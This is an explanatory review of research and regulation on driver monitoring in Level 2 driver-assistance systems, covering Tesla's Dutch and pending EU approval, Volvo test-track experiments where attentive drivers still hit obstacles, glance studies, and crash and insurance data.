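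At a UN meeting in January 2026, China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier driver-assistance rules before amending them again, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*. The chair of the group drafting the changes replied that each new set added uses and was not meant to correct safety problems in the last one. This did not answer the question, since the earlier rules could have problems that nobody has measured. Norway welcomed the stronger monitoring of drivers but worried that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres would bring assistance too close to full automation.

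China was developing its own national standard for these systems at the time of that meeting. The industry ministry published a draft of this mandatory standard for comment in September 2025. It would require systems to check both the driver's hands and gaze. A Chinese standard matters a great deal for how people drive, because most new cars in China have Level 2 assistance.

The United States has no federal rule requiring Level 2 systems to monitor the driver's hands or eyes. Manufacturers choose the sensors and set the timings, so Ford can wait 15 seconds before the first hands-on alert. The NTSB has called for national performance requirements, but it can only make recommendations.

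### Tesla's Dutch approval and the European vote

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) under Regulation 171, according to The Next Web (2026). Drivers in the Netherlands may take their hands off the wheel in suitable conditions, but they remain legally responsible and must keep watching the road. RDW says sensors track where the driver is looking and check that the driver's hands are "available" to take the wheel.

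Checking that a driver's hands are available comes closer to measuring readiness than measuring torque does, because a driver with empty hands in their lap can reach the wheel sooner than one holding a phone and a cup of coffee. However, the driver with empty hands still loses time reaching for the wheel.

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* argues that continuous, strict driver monitoring makes the system "at least as safe" as other driver assistance. An earlier statement, quoted in *Dutch authorities have officially approved Tesla's FSD self-driving tech*, called the system "safer". RDW assessed and tested the system for more than 18 months, so it may have good evidence for either claim. But *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reported that RDW sealed its safety review at Tesla's request, so outsiders cannot check.

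The Finnish regulator Traficom notes that European authorities could already approve hands-off driving on motorways, and Ford's BlueCruise had such an approval. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) objects that Tesla's approval could lead to hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads across the EU. This is a stronger objection than ETSC's general doubts about eye tracking, because a country road often leaves no spare room for correcting a drift. Even if a camera confirms that the driver was watching when the steering failed, they still need time to reach the wheel.

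EU countries have not yet voted on whether to extend the approval to the whole union. They were expected to vote in October, but the agenda for 6 October set aside only 25 minutes for further discussion (Loupia, 2026, *Tesla repousse encore l'arrivée de son FSD dans l'Union européenne*). Germany's transport minister came out in favour that month (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*). By late November, 12 of the 27 countries supported approval (Prior, 2026, *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*). Approval needs at least 15 countries, which must together represent 65% of the EU's population.

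The committee may next vote at its meeting on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December. Tesla has renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving, which describes the driver's role more accurately. According to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*, the European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must also make safety-related changes before the system can receive EU-wide approval.

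## Experiments on drivers who were watching with hands on the wheel

The main evidence that drivers can hold the wheel, look straight at an obstacle and still hit it comes from a test track near Gothenburg. Volvo researchers had people supervise a car that drove itself very reliably for half an hour, and then placed an obstacle in its path.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments with 106 drivers. The car braked by itself for 30 of them. The other 76 had to avoid the obstacle themselves, and 21 of them (28%) hit it while looking at it.

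### Half an hour behind a lead car

Participants sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that steered itself and followed a robot-driven XC90 at up to 70 km/h. There was no other traffic. Two experimenters rode along, one as a backup driver. After 30 minutes, the car came through a bend from which participants could see an obstacle in their lane, 11 to 14 seconds ahead (the published accounts differ). The lead car then hid the obstacle again until it swerved, when the participant was about three seconds, or 60 metres, from the obstacle. The obstacle was either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag.

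Three seconds was enough time to avoid the obstacle. At 70 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² can stop within 60 metres if braking starts in the first 1.7 seconds. Swerving was easier than stopping because the oncoming lane was empty. All 55 drivers who avoided the obstacle steered round it, and only six of them also braked.

The experiments differed mainly in what participants knew and which reminders they got.

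| Experiment | Drivers | Instructions | Reminders | Car braked for the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 30 | The car can drive itself for the whole trip, but supervise it | None | Yes |
| Handbook | 16 | Two pages on the system's limits and the driver's responsibility | To watch the road | No |
| Class | 60 | Half an hour of teaching, with videos of situations the car cannot handle | To watch the road and, for half the drivers, to hold the wheel | No |

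In the basic experiment, nobody reminded participants to pay attention. All 30 looked away from the road for more than two seconds at least once, and 11 did so for more than eight seconds. One was asleep when the obstacle appeared, and later pressed the accelerator when an experimenter asked them to brake. Only one participant steered before the car began to brake two seconds from impact.

Reminders largely solved this problem. In the other two experiments, an experimenter watched the driver's face on video and triggered a message when the driver looked away for 3.4 seconds at once or for too long in total, much as a good camera system would. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, drivers looked at the road 93% of the time, compared with 76% in the basic experiment. Drivers who had to hold the wheel got a message after five seconds without contact and a sound after ten, which is much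 stricter than the 15 seconds Ford allows. Of these 30 drivers, 28 had a hand on the wheel 13.5 seconds before the obstacle.

Yet the crash rate was much the same in every group.

| Instructions and hands-on requirement | Obstacle | Drivers | Hit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handbook, no requirement | Bag | 16 | 5 |
| Class, no requirement | Bag | 15 | 4 |
| Class, no requirement | Car | 15 | 3 |
| Class, requirement | Bag | 15 | 4 |
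| Class, requirement | Car | 15 | 5 |

Among the drivers who took the class, 9 of 30 crashed with the hands-on requirement and 7 of 30 without it. Seven of the nine were holding the wheel 15 seconds before they crashed. The other two were apparently the only two who had let go despite the requirement. If so, 25% of the drivers who held the wheel crashed (7 of 28).

The teaching did not help much either. Among drivers who faced the bag and were not required to keep their hands on the wheel, 5 of 16 hit it after reading the handbook and 4 of 15 after taking the class. Those who took the class had been told that the car did not detect objects on the road.

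### Expecting the car to act

Victor and colleagues call the cause an expectation mismatch, in which the driver sees the hazard but expects the car to deal with it, and so acts late or not at all. They compare it to two players who each leave a ball for the other to catch.

The drivers' own explanations fit this. One who hit the bag had been about to steer but "thought the car would steer away from the bag". Of the 16 who crashed after taking the class, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act. When the researchers asked why they had trusted the car so much, several said it had steadily kept its lane and its distance from the car ahead. That was poor evidence that it would avoid the bag, since a car can follow another car perfectly without being able to detect a garbage bag. But the drivers had experienced the steady driving first-hand for half an hour, and this seems to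 have influenced them more than a classroom warning up to two weeks earlier.

In the handbook experiment, 16 drivers were in a car that drifted into the next lane about 15 minutes before it reached the bag, and 6 of them let it drift. Five of the 16 then hit the bag, roughly the same proportion as in the groups that had not seen the car make a mistake.

Another possible explanation is that some of these drivers did not notice the obstacle until it was too late. Ten of the 21 who crashed said they had not seen it before the lead car swerved, although the video shows their eyes pointing towards it when it first came into view. People can look directly at something without noticing it, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Victor and colleagues mention this possibility but think the drivers were paying attention and predicted wrongly.

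For those ten drivers, the case for a wrong prediction depends on the last three seconds. It is still fairly good, because nearly everyone was looking at the road during the last two seconds, and an inflatable car directly ahead is hard to overlook.

But the drivers who crashed had been less attentive than the others. Among those who took the class, 6 of the 16 who crashed glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with 3 of the 44 who did not crash. A follow-up analysis by Tivesten and colleagues found that about 70% of those who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead during the half-hour drive. Inattention and misplaced trust probably went together, since people who are sure the car will cope have less reason to watch it.

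### From surprise to steering

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) re-examined the videos of the 76 drivers and timed the first visible sign of surprise, the first touch of the wheel, the start of steering and the start of braking. The table gives the median time from each of these to the moment the car reached the obstacle. The comparison of hands-on requirements covers only drivers who took the class.

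| Drivers | First sign of surprise | Start of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on requirement (30) | 7.5 s | 1.3 s |
| No requirement (30) | 7.6 s | 1.6 s |
| High trust (46) | 7.6 s | 1.1 s |
| Low trust (26) | 7.3 s | 1.9 s |

Drivers who had to hold the wheel steered slightly later than drivers who did not have to, though a difference this small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53).

Trust mattered much more. After the drive, participants rated their trust in the car to handle the obstacle from 1 to 7. High-trust and low-trust drivers showed surprise at about the same time, but high-trust drivers began to steer 0.8 seconds later than low-trust drivers, by which time the car had travelled another 16 metres. Among drivers whose hands were not already on the wheel, those with high trust reached for it 1.2 seconds before the obstacle, and those with low trust 2.4 seconds before. All 21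 drivers who crashed had high trust, but another 25 high-trust drivers avoided the obstacle, so trust alone does not explain who crashed.

Pipkorn and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the trust ratings, which is that drivers gave them after hitting or missing the obstacle. Someone who has just driven into a bag without touching the wheel may say "I trusted the car" because it is the easiest explanation. The timings are better evidence because they come from video. They show that drivers who later reported high trust noticed something as early as the others and then waited longer.

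Even the low-trust drivers typically took about five seconds to start steering after they were surprised. Some of that delay was sensible, since the lead car was hiding the obstacle and they could not yet see what to steer round. They could have braked, but hardly anyone did.

The type of obstacle affected how drivers crashed but not how often. Drivers who took the class showed surprise two seconds earlier for the inflatable car than for the bag, probably because the car was bigger, yet 8 of 30 hit the car and 8 of 30 hit the bag. Everyone who avoided the obstacle steered, so the totals imply that seven of the eight who hit the car started to steer too late, while only three of the eight who hit the bag steered at all. Some of those who never steered may have decided that the bag was safe to run over, which is sometimes the right decision on a real road.

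Pipkorn and colleagues attribute the delay to what the driver expects the car to do. As a car approaches an object, the object's image grows faster and faster, and this growth eventually prompts the driver to brake or steer. A driver who expects the car to brake tolerates more growth before acting, because an approach that would be alarming in manual driving is what they expect to see before the automation responds.

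In a 2019 simulator study by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues, some participants used adaptive cruise control and others used ordinary cruise control. When the car ahead braked and the adaptive system failed without warning, its users braked later than the users of ordinary cruise control. Foot position is unlikely to explain the difference, since both systems let drivers take their feet off the pedals, but the users of ordinary cruise control knew they had to brake themselves.

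A more recent simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, reports a similar result. Drivers supervising a hands-off system began to brake or steer later than manual drivers when a hazard developed. The researchers also found a difference in how soon drivers first looked at one of the hazards, but suspected it was due to chance. Because the Level 2 drivers had their hands off the wheel, the study cannot separate the effect of expectation from that of hand position.

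### A take-over request before the same event

In *The automation effect*, a thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Pipkorn (2020) concludes that requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel neither made them steer earlier nor prevented crashes. This conclusion draws on the same 76 drivers, so it is not independent confirmation. Pipkorn also describes a second test-track experiment, which had a very different outcome.

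In that experiment, the car was fully responsible for driving, and participants did not have to supervise it. Shortly before an obstacle came into view, the car issued a take-over request. Every participant took over and nobody crashed, whether the automation had been driving for a short or a longer time (under 15 minutes in both cases). They responded to the obstacle about as well as they did after driving manually. Pipkorn (2022) reports in a later doctoral thesis, *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, that the crash rate fell to zero when a take-over request came before the same event.

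People who had been free to ignore the road did better than people who had been watching it with their hands on the wheel, probably because the takeover request made it clear to the first group that they had to avoid the obstacle themselves. When the obstacle appeared, the automation was off and they were driving, so they had no reason to wait for the car to act.

However, the drivers who got a request also got more time, had used the automation for a shorter period and were no longer using it when they met the obstacle. An experiment that changed only the request and left the driver supervising the car would isolate the request's effect.

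The result would also be hard to reproduce in a real Level 2 car. The researchers knew where the obstacle was, so they could time the request. A real system would have to detect the bag first, and could then often brake instead. A request is more useful for limits that the car can predict, but even then it has to come early. In Pipkorn's later work, drivers looked at the road less for up to 15 seconds after a request than they did in manual driving.

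### Telling drivers what the car can do

If expectations are the problem, more accurate information might help. Researchers at Virginia Tech tested this for NHTSA with 96 drivers (Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin, 2021, *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*). They modified a car so that its automatic steering could work well or badly. In the bad setting, the car wandered from side to side within the lane and could not follow curves. The researchers told half the drivers that they would "likely need to intervene" and the other half that they might have to do so only in rare circumstances. The description matched the car for only half the drivers.

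After about 45 minutes on public roads, participants drove on a test track at 40 mph, sometimes while texting or watching a video. Then, for some, a safety driver in the back seat secretly steered the car over the lane marking. For others, the car in front unexpectedly swerved away to reveal another car that had just slowed to 20 mph.

On public roads, drivers who had been told that the steering was very capable had three times the odds of keeping their hands off the wheel most of the time, whether or not the steering was in fact capable, though this estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 9.3). Neither what drivers were told nor the quality of the steering had a detectable effect on how long it took to resolve the surprise event. In 13 cases the driver had not reacted after six seconds, and an experimenter stepped in.

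The result for the slow car is weak evidence against training. The descriptions differed only in what they told drivers about steering, so they gave drivers little reason to respond differently to a slow vehicle ahead. The class in the Volvo experiments is a fairer test of instructions because it dealt with obstacles directly, and about a quarter of the drivers who took it still crashed.

Several drivers who were watching the road did not brake for the slow car, and told the researchers that they wanted to "see what the car would do". Waiting did no harm here because the adaptive cruise control was working and could slow the car, but the drivers near Gothenburg who waited hit the obstacle. Each time a car handles a situation without the driver, the driver has another reason to wait next time. The Virginia Tech report describes an earlier simulator experiment, by Itoh in 2012, in which drivers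 who had repeatedly watched adaptive cruise control slow for stopping cars seemed to conclude that it would also slow for cars that had already stopped. Ford's system does not slow for stopped cars when it is travelling above 65 mph.

The study did not require anyone to hold the wheel, so it cannot show whether such a requirement works. But it adds to the doubts about using hands on the wheel to measure attention. Participants were more likely to have a hand on the wheel while texting or watching a video than while doing nothing else, perhaps to compensate for looking away. A sensor in the wheel would therefore have detected hands more often when drivers were looking at the road less.

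### An experiment in which holding the wheel helped

One experiment did find a large benefit from holding the wheel. Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020), in *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, tested 91 students at Delft University of Technology in a simple desktop simulator. Each drive lasted less than three minutes, and participants did a memory task on a laptop to one side throughout. The automation did not react to either of two obstacles in the road. Participants had about five seconds to respond to the first, a fallen tree, and about two seconds to respond to the second, a stalled motorcycle.

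Two groups of 13 supervised the automation, one with a hand on the wheel and the other with hands off.

| Supervising drivers | No response to the tree | No response to the motorcycle |
|---|---|---|
| Hands off the wheel | 10 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Hand on the wheel | 2 of 13 | 2 of 13 |

The difference for the tree is unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher exact test on these counts, p = 0.005). The two groups were visually distracted for similar shares of the time, 74% and 76%, so looking at the road more does not explain it. Cabrall and colleagues suggest that touching the wheel reminds people that they are responsible for driving and prepares them to steer.

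If that is right, a hands-on requirement can affect drivers' expectations as well as their movement time. But the reminder may have come from the instruction itself. A student told to take both hands off the wheel of an unfamiliar simulator may not know whether they are supposed to grab it when a tree appears. Cabrall and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have been confused about which responses were allowed. One collision would have been enough to clear up that confusion, and the groups no longer differed by the time the motorcycle appeared.

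The Volvo drivers, by contrast, had heard repeatedly that they could and should intervene, even if they weren't required to keep their hands on the wheel, and reminders kept their eyes on the road. Holding the wheel may make little difference for drivers who already know they should intervene, and more for drivers who are distracted or confused. That would explain why the two experiments disagree, but their methods differ too much to settle whether it is true.

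Another 12 participants drove the same route manually while doing the memory task. They looked away 53% of the time and hit nothing.

Cabrall and colleagues were mainly interested in a third arrangement, a form of augmented control called backup control. The participant drove, and the car took over only when an eye tracker detected that they were distracted. In one version it took over whenever they looked away for too long, and in another only if it also predicted a collision or a departure from the road. Drivers with backup control failed to notice an obstacle, or did not try to avoid it, in 3 of 102 encounters, compared with 16 of 52 for supervising drivers. This supports the idea that people who are driving do not wait for the car to act.

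The prototype performed badly. Cars with backup control hit the obstacle in 45 of 102 encounters. In 19 of these collisions the driver was trying to avoid the obstacle but could not get control back from the automation, and in 18 the software had malfunctioned. The version that also waited for a predicted danger had 33 collisions in 50 encounters, compared with 12 in 52 for the version that responded to distraction alone. Cabrall and colleagues say that the extra condition did not make driving less safe, but they base this on how long cars spent off the road and how safe drivers felt. The drivers' behaviour was encouraging, but the results provide little evidence about whether such a car would be safe.

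### What a null result for hands can show

The Volvo experiments show that holding the wheel and looking at the road do not guarantee that a driver will respond. About seven drivers did both and still failed to avoid the obstacle. This finding doesn't need a large sample, because one clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a driver who does both will avoid the obstacle.

These results do not show that a hands-on requirement is useless. There were 9 crashes among the 30 drivers with the requirement and 7 among the 30 without it, which gives a rough 95% confidence interval from 16 percentage points fewer crashes to 29 points more. The requirement could therefore have prevented two thirds of the crashes, or more than doubled them, and the experiment could not have reliably detected either effect.

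Hand position also had little chance to matter in this set-up. Drivers could glimpse the obstacle many seconds before they had to steer, and those with their hands in their laps could use that time to reach for the wheel. In a sharp bend, nothing warns the driver that the steering is about to fail, so the time saved by already holding the wheel matters more. Pipkorn and colleagues say that their result may not apply to steering failures. They cite a 2017 study by Llaneras, Cannon and Green in which drivers who ignored reminders to watch the road coped better with a lane drift if the system then required them to hold the wheel.

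The 28% crash rate is not an estimate for real roads either, because several features of the experiments may have raised it. All the participants worked for Volvo and may have trusted a Volvo more than other people would. Two experimenters rode with them, so they could reasonably assume that nobody would let them come to harm. Some who hit the bag said that it was a controlled test and that a collision probably would not have been dangerous. The automation was also better than most of what people can buy. It drove about 20 miles, usually without a mistake, while the cars that AAA tested in 2020 had a problem about every 8 miles.

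Other features of the experiment may have lowered the share of drivers who hit the obstacle. Participants knew someone was watching them, and most had recently taken a class on obstacles the car would not detect. They met the obstacle after half an hour, while an owner may drive for a year before meeting one. As real systems become more reliable, they will become more like the one in the experiment, and owners will have more reason to trust them.

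A better test of the hands-on-wheel requirement would compare drivers with and without it when a hazard appears that they haven't glimpsed earlier. It would also need many more drivers than the 30 the Volvo researchers had. For an 80% chance of detecting a worthwhile drop in the crash rate, such as from 25% to 15%, researchers would need about 250 drivers in each group.

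## Driver attention in ordinary use

The Volvo drivers near Gothenburg kept their eyes on the road largely because an experimenter reminded them whenever they looked away. Someone driving to work has only the car's own reminders, and may use the system for months before it misses anything serious. Most studies of ordinary driving find that people look away and do other things more when the automation is on, but it is much less clear whether they crash more.

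### Why a reliable system is hard to watch

In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had radar operators spend two hours watching the hand of a rigged clock for irregular movements. Their accuracy fell sharply after 30 minutes, according to Scientific American, and newer versions have found a decline after only 15. This decline, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement, also affects people who supervise machines. Undark's *The Real Flaw in Tesla's Autopilot* describes a flight simulation in which participants were more likely to notice an automation failure in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten.

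Supervising a partially automated car is more like watching Mackworth's clock than steering by hand is, because a car steered by hand soon starts to drift if the driver stops paying attention. Cabrall (2019), in *Human Factors of Monitoring Driving Automation*, reviewed the vigilance research and found that supervising drivers face several of the conditions that make the decrement likely. They spend long, monotonous periods waiting for rare signals that could come at any time or place and need a quick response. Heavy traffic gives them more to do than an empty motorway, where an hour may pass with nothing to notice. The cars that AAA tested in traffic in 2025 had a notable event about every nine minutes, most often another vehicle cutting in or poor lane centring.

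Drivers also learn from looking away. Someone who reads a message for four seconds and looks up to find the car still in its lane has learned, correctly, that this is usually safe. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation* found that American drivers in general trusted assistive technology more in 2025 than in 2019 and had fewer concerns about it.

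The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in a 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate what they can and leave people with the rest, which tends to be the rare and difficult cases. People must also monitor the machine, which they do badly. As the automation improves, they get less practice at the task it performs, so they are less ready to take over suddenly when it fails.

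It doesn't follow that better automation causes more crashes. As a rough model:

crashes per mile = hazards the car misses per mile × share of those hazards that the driver also misses

Suppose a system misses one hazard every 1,000 miles and its driver misses 1% of those, so there is one crash every 100,000 miles. If an improved system misses one hazard every 10,000 miles and the driver stays just as alert, crashes fall to one every million miles. But if the driver now misses 28% of the hazards, the share of drivers who hit the obstacle on Volvo's test track, there is a crash about every 36,000 miles. The two systems are equally safe if the driver of the better one misses 10%. The mileages are invented, but in general a better system reduces crashes only if the share of hazards its driver misses rises by a smaller factor than the system's own misses fall.

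### Where drivers look

Gaspar and Carney (2019), in *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, filmed ten people who commuted in a Tesla Model S for a week on a busy interstate, using Autopilot as much as they felt comfortable with. Overall, the drivers spent 74% of their glance time on the road ahead and 13% on the instrument panel. With Autopilot on, their single glances were longer, and so were their longest periods of looking away from the road. Gaspar and Carney suggest that automation makes drivers more willing to take unusually long looks away from the road, the kind most likely to coincide with a sudden hazard.

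*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) uses a larger set of glances, from before and after 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off on a motorway without any emergency. Drivers looked away from the road for longer with Autopilot on. They looked most often, and longest, at places unrelated to driving, down or towards the centre console, and 22% of those glances lasted more than two seconds. They did not compensate by looking at the road for longer in between. They also made fewer off-road glances that help with driving, which could matter to a driver who has to swerve and needs to know what is in the next lane.

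Boredom cannot explain all of this. *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, which followed 16 Tesla owners in free-flowing motorway traffic, found that drivers looked down and at the centre console more immediately after they switched Autopilot on. The proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%. The vigilance decrement takes many minutes to develop, so these owners were probably acting on trust built up on earlier trips, or had switched Autopilot on to do something else.

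The second possibility makes the evidence harder to interpret. If a driver was going to read a message anyway and turned on Autopilot first, the automation did not cause the distraction, and the driver may even be safer for having used it. Researchers usually compare periods with the system on and off, which cannot rule this out. A project by the AAA Foundation and Virginia Tech will examine whether people turn the system on when they plan to do something distracting or are getting sleepy, using data on more than 230 drivers, each observed for up to 18 months. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025), which describes the project, also notes that most earlier research used the first versions of these systems, sometimes with drivers who were new to the car.

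### The first weeks and afterwards

The most detailed study of how behaviour changes with use is *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Twenty-nine people around Boston each borrowed a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, required hands on the wheel and checked for them with a torque sensor. The researchers coded video of motorway driving for "visual-manual" activities, such as holding a phone, using the touchscreen, eating and grooming.

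Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. The table gives the share of driving time each group spent on these activities.

| Group and period | Driving manually | Using Pilot Assist | Hours of Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, weeks 1 and 2 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 1.6 |
| A, weeks 3 and 4 | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B, weeks 1 and 2 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 2.4 |
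| B, weeks 3 and 4 | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C, weeks 1 and 2 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.0 |
| C, weeks 3 and 4 | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

Groups A and B were more careful with Pilot Assist than without it at first, and less careful later. We would expect this if people watch an unfamiliar system closely and then learn to trust it. But the last column calls for caution, because Group B's 24.7% comes from only 0.6 hours of driving. That is about nine minutes of activity among ten people, nearly all of it eating, drinking, grooming and the like, so one or two people eating a long breakfast could account for most of it.

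The figures for group C come from almost 26 hours of driving with Pilot Assist. These nine drivers were distracted from the start, which *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, the 2025 journal version, calls unexpected. They differed from the other groups in several ways, and the study cannot show which of these mattered. The researchers had chosen people who drove a lot on motorways and had given them training that stressed the system's benefits, while the other groups heard more about its limits. Group C's cars were also the only ones with the second software update, which made the warnings to hold the wheel more urgent. Spending a third of the time on other activities does not necessarily mean looking away for that long, since the largest category for group C across all kinds of driving was holding a phone.

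Drivers in this study often kept their hands on the wheel while their attention was elsewhere. Group C's drivers had both hands off for no more than 2% of their time with Pilot Assist, but they were doing something else for about a third of it, so a torque sensor would rarely have flagged them. Group A's drivers let go more. In the last two weeks, their odds of driving with both hands off were 17 times as high with Pilot Assist as without it (95% confidence interval 3 to 88), though the share of time rose only from 0.6% to 6.2%. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) originally reported odds 12 times as high, before the researchers found errors in their video coding.

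A companion study, IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), shows drivers adapting to the reminders. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot monitored drivers only through steering torque. In a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, they triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. In roughly half of these cases, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough for the sensor to detect.

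Between the first week and the fourth, the number of initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while the number that escalated fell by 64%. Drivers had learned how long they had to respond and how to stop the warning, so the fall in escalations does not show that they were becoming more attentive. Around each reminder, they looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more than they had at first. Most drivers did not push the system to its limit, and one person accounted for 12 of the 16 times it locked a driver out.

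Virginia Tech recorded 50 owners in their own cars for a year, and lent Level 2 cars to another 120 drivers for four weeks each. *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (2022) cites the owners' data as showing that drivers kept their eyes on driving-related tasks for less of the time when Level 2 automation was on. So the effect does not seem limited to people trying out a borrowed car.

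In the same recordings, Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Technology*, found errors of judgement, largely speeding, in 11% of the owners' driving samples with the automation on and 17.5% with it available but off. Drivers of the lent cars, however, sped more with it on than with no assistance. This contrast is weak evidence that experience makes people more sensible, because the researchers sampled the two groups differently. They matched the owners' samples for vehicle speed, among other things, so any difference in speeding must come largely from the speed limits on the roads, and they did not match the lent-car samples. Neither comparison shows whether people choose a higher speed because the car is helping them drive.

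### Hands-free systems

Most of these studies used systems that required hands on the wheel, and there is much less road evidence about attention in hands-free cars. In a survey of regular users, 53% of people with General Motors' hands-free Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, according to Automotive Fleet's *Partial Automation Prompts Multitasking in Early Adopters* (2022). The figure was 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, both of which required hands on the wheel. Autopilot users were much closer to Super Cruise users than to ProPILOT users, which is hard to explain if letting go of the wheel is what makes people complacent. The name, the marketing and the kind of person who buys each car may matter more, although survey answers don't necessarily match behavior on the road.

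When Super Cruise stops, drivers also have to work out what has happened. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023) found that after the system switched itself off, drivers made shorter glances at the road and kept looking back and forth between the road and the instrument cluster. They were probably looking for an explanation, which is reasonable, but a driver approaching a bend may not have a second to spare for that. A sound or a light at the edge of the windscreen might tell drivers enough without making them look down.

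To compare hands-free and hands-on versions of a system fairly, researchers would have to give the same people both versions for several months, because people who buy different cars differ in too many other ways.

### Evidence that drivers stay vigilant

The best-known result on the other side is from an MIT study, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019). Fridman and colleagues examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements, found 8,729 "tricky situations" among them, and judged that the driver had responded in time in every one. Drivers acted before the problem developed in about 91% of cases, according to *MIT Study*, a post by Rei on the technology site Slashdot. Fridman and colleagues call this "functional vigilance", which includes detecting trouble and choosing sensibly when to let the car drive.

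The result is less surprising given how the researchers chose the cases. Every case began with a disengagement, so the data would not include a driver who overlooked a hazard and left Autopilot on but did not crash. The data also contained no crashes, and the researchers judged by eye whether a response was timely.

Participants also met tricky situations often, at least once every 13 miles on average over about 112,000 miles on Autopilot. Drivers who have to step in that often get plenty of practice and have little reason to trust the system blindly. Fridman and colleagues acknowledge that Autopilot's imperfections may have kept people alert, which fits Bainbridge's argument that more reliable automation leaves operators less prepared to take over. As the software improves, the result becomes a poorer guide to how drivers will behave.

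The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users Comes With Massive Caveats* adds that the study recruited many owners through Tesla forums, where people may have wanted Autopilot to look good. The writer, Edward Niedermeyer, says openly that he fell out with Fridman, but the concern about recruitment is valid regardless. That concern applies less to the Volvo study, whose drivers did not own the cars.

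The MIT findings are compatible with the glance studies. People can look at their phones more on a quiet road and still take over in good time when they see roadworks ahead. Managing their attention this way helps drivers cope with hazards they can anticipate, but not with a deer or a broken-down car that a van hides until the last moment.

An experiment by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety and the University of Utah also provides contrary evidence. Participants responded to small, frequent signals while they drove, which measures mental workload because busier people respond more slowly. The foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior Under Partial Vehicle Automation* reports a higher workload at Level 2 than without automation, and suggests that drivers may have paid more attention to their surroundings. This fits the caution that Volvo's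 groups A and B showed in their first two weeks. But a driver puzzling over an unfamiliar dashboard would also respond slowly, so a higher workload doesn't necessarily mean that drivers watched the road more closely.

### Crash rates and insurance claims

Cars with partial automation should crash more if drivers pay less attention and the car does not make up for it, and less if the car more than makes up for it. So far, researchers have not convincingly found either an increase or a decrease in crashes.

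Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, examined whether partial automation reduced crashes beyond the reduction from emergency braking and lane departure prevention. The study used police-reported crashes in 17 American states involving Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. The table shows the difference in crash rates between cars with partial automation and cars with only those crash-avoidance features.

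| Car and type of crash | On motorways | On roads with limits up to 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, hitting the vehicle ahead | 26% lower (45% lower to no difference) | 43% lower (20% to 59% lower) |
| Nissan, leaving the lane | 25% lower (44% lower to no difference) | 31% lower (7% to 49% lower) |
| BMW, leaving the lane | 11% lower (32% lower to 17% higher) | No significant difference |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. Nissans with the system had about a quarter fewer of these crashes on motorways, but they did at least as well on slow roads, where people rarely use the system and its lane centring works only behind another vehicle. Something else about these cars or their owners must therefore explain at least part of the difference. Better headlights are one possible explanation, since the gap in lane departures was larger in the dark.

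Cicchino knew how far the cars had travelled but not on which roads. If owners with partial automation do more of their driving on motorways than other owners do, the figures understate the system's benefit on motorways and exaggerate it on slower roads. The data cannot show how much of the pattern this explains.

Insurance claims support the same conclusion. Cicchino summarises 2021 studies by the Highway Loss Data Institute, IIHS's sister organisation. Nissans with emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and adding partial automation made no further difference. BMWs with emergency braking had 13% fewer of these claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer, but adding lane centring made no further difference. Even the benefit of cruise control is doubtful, because BMWs with it also had a better version of emergency braking.

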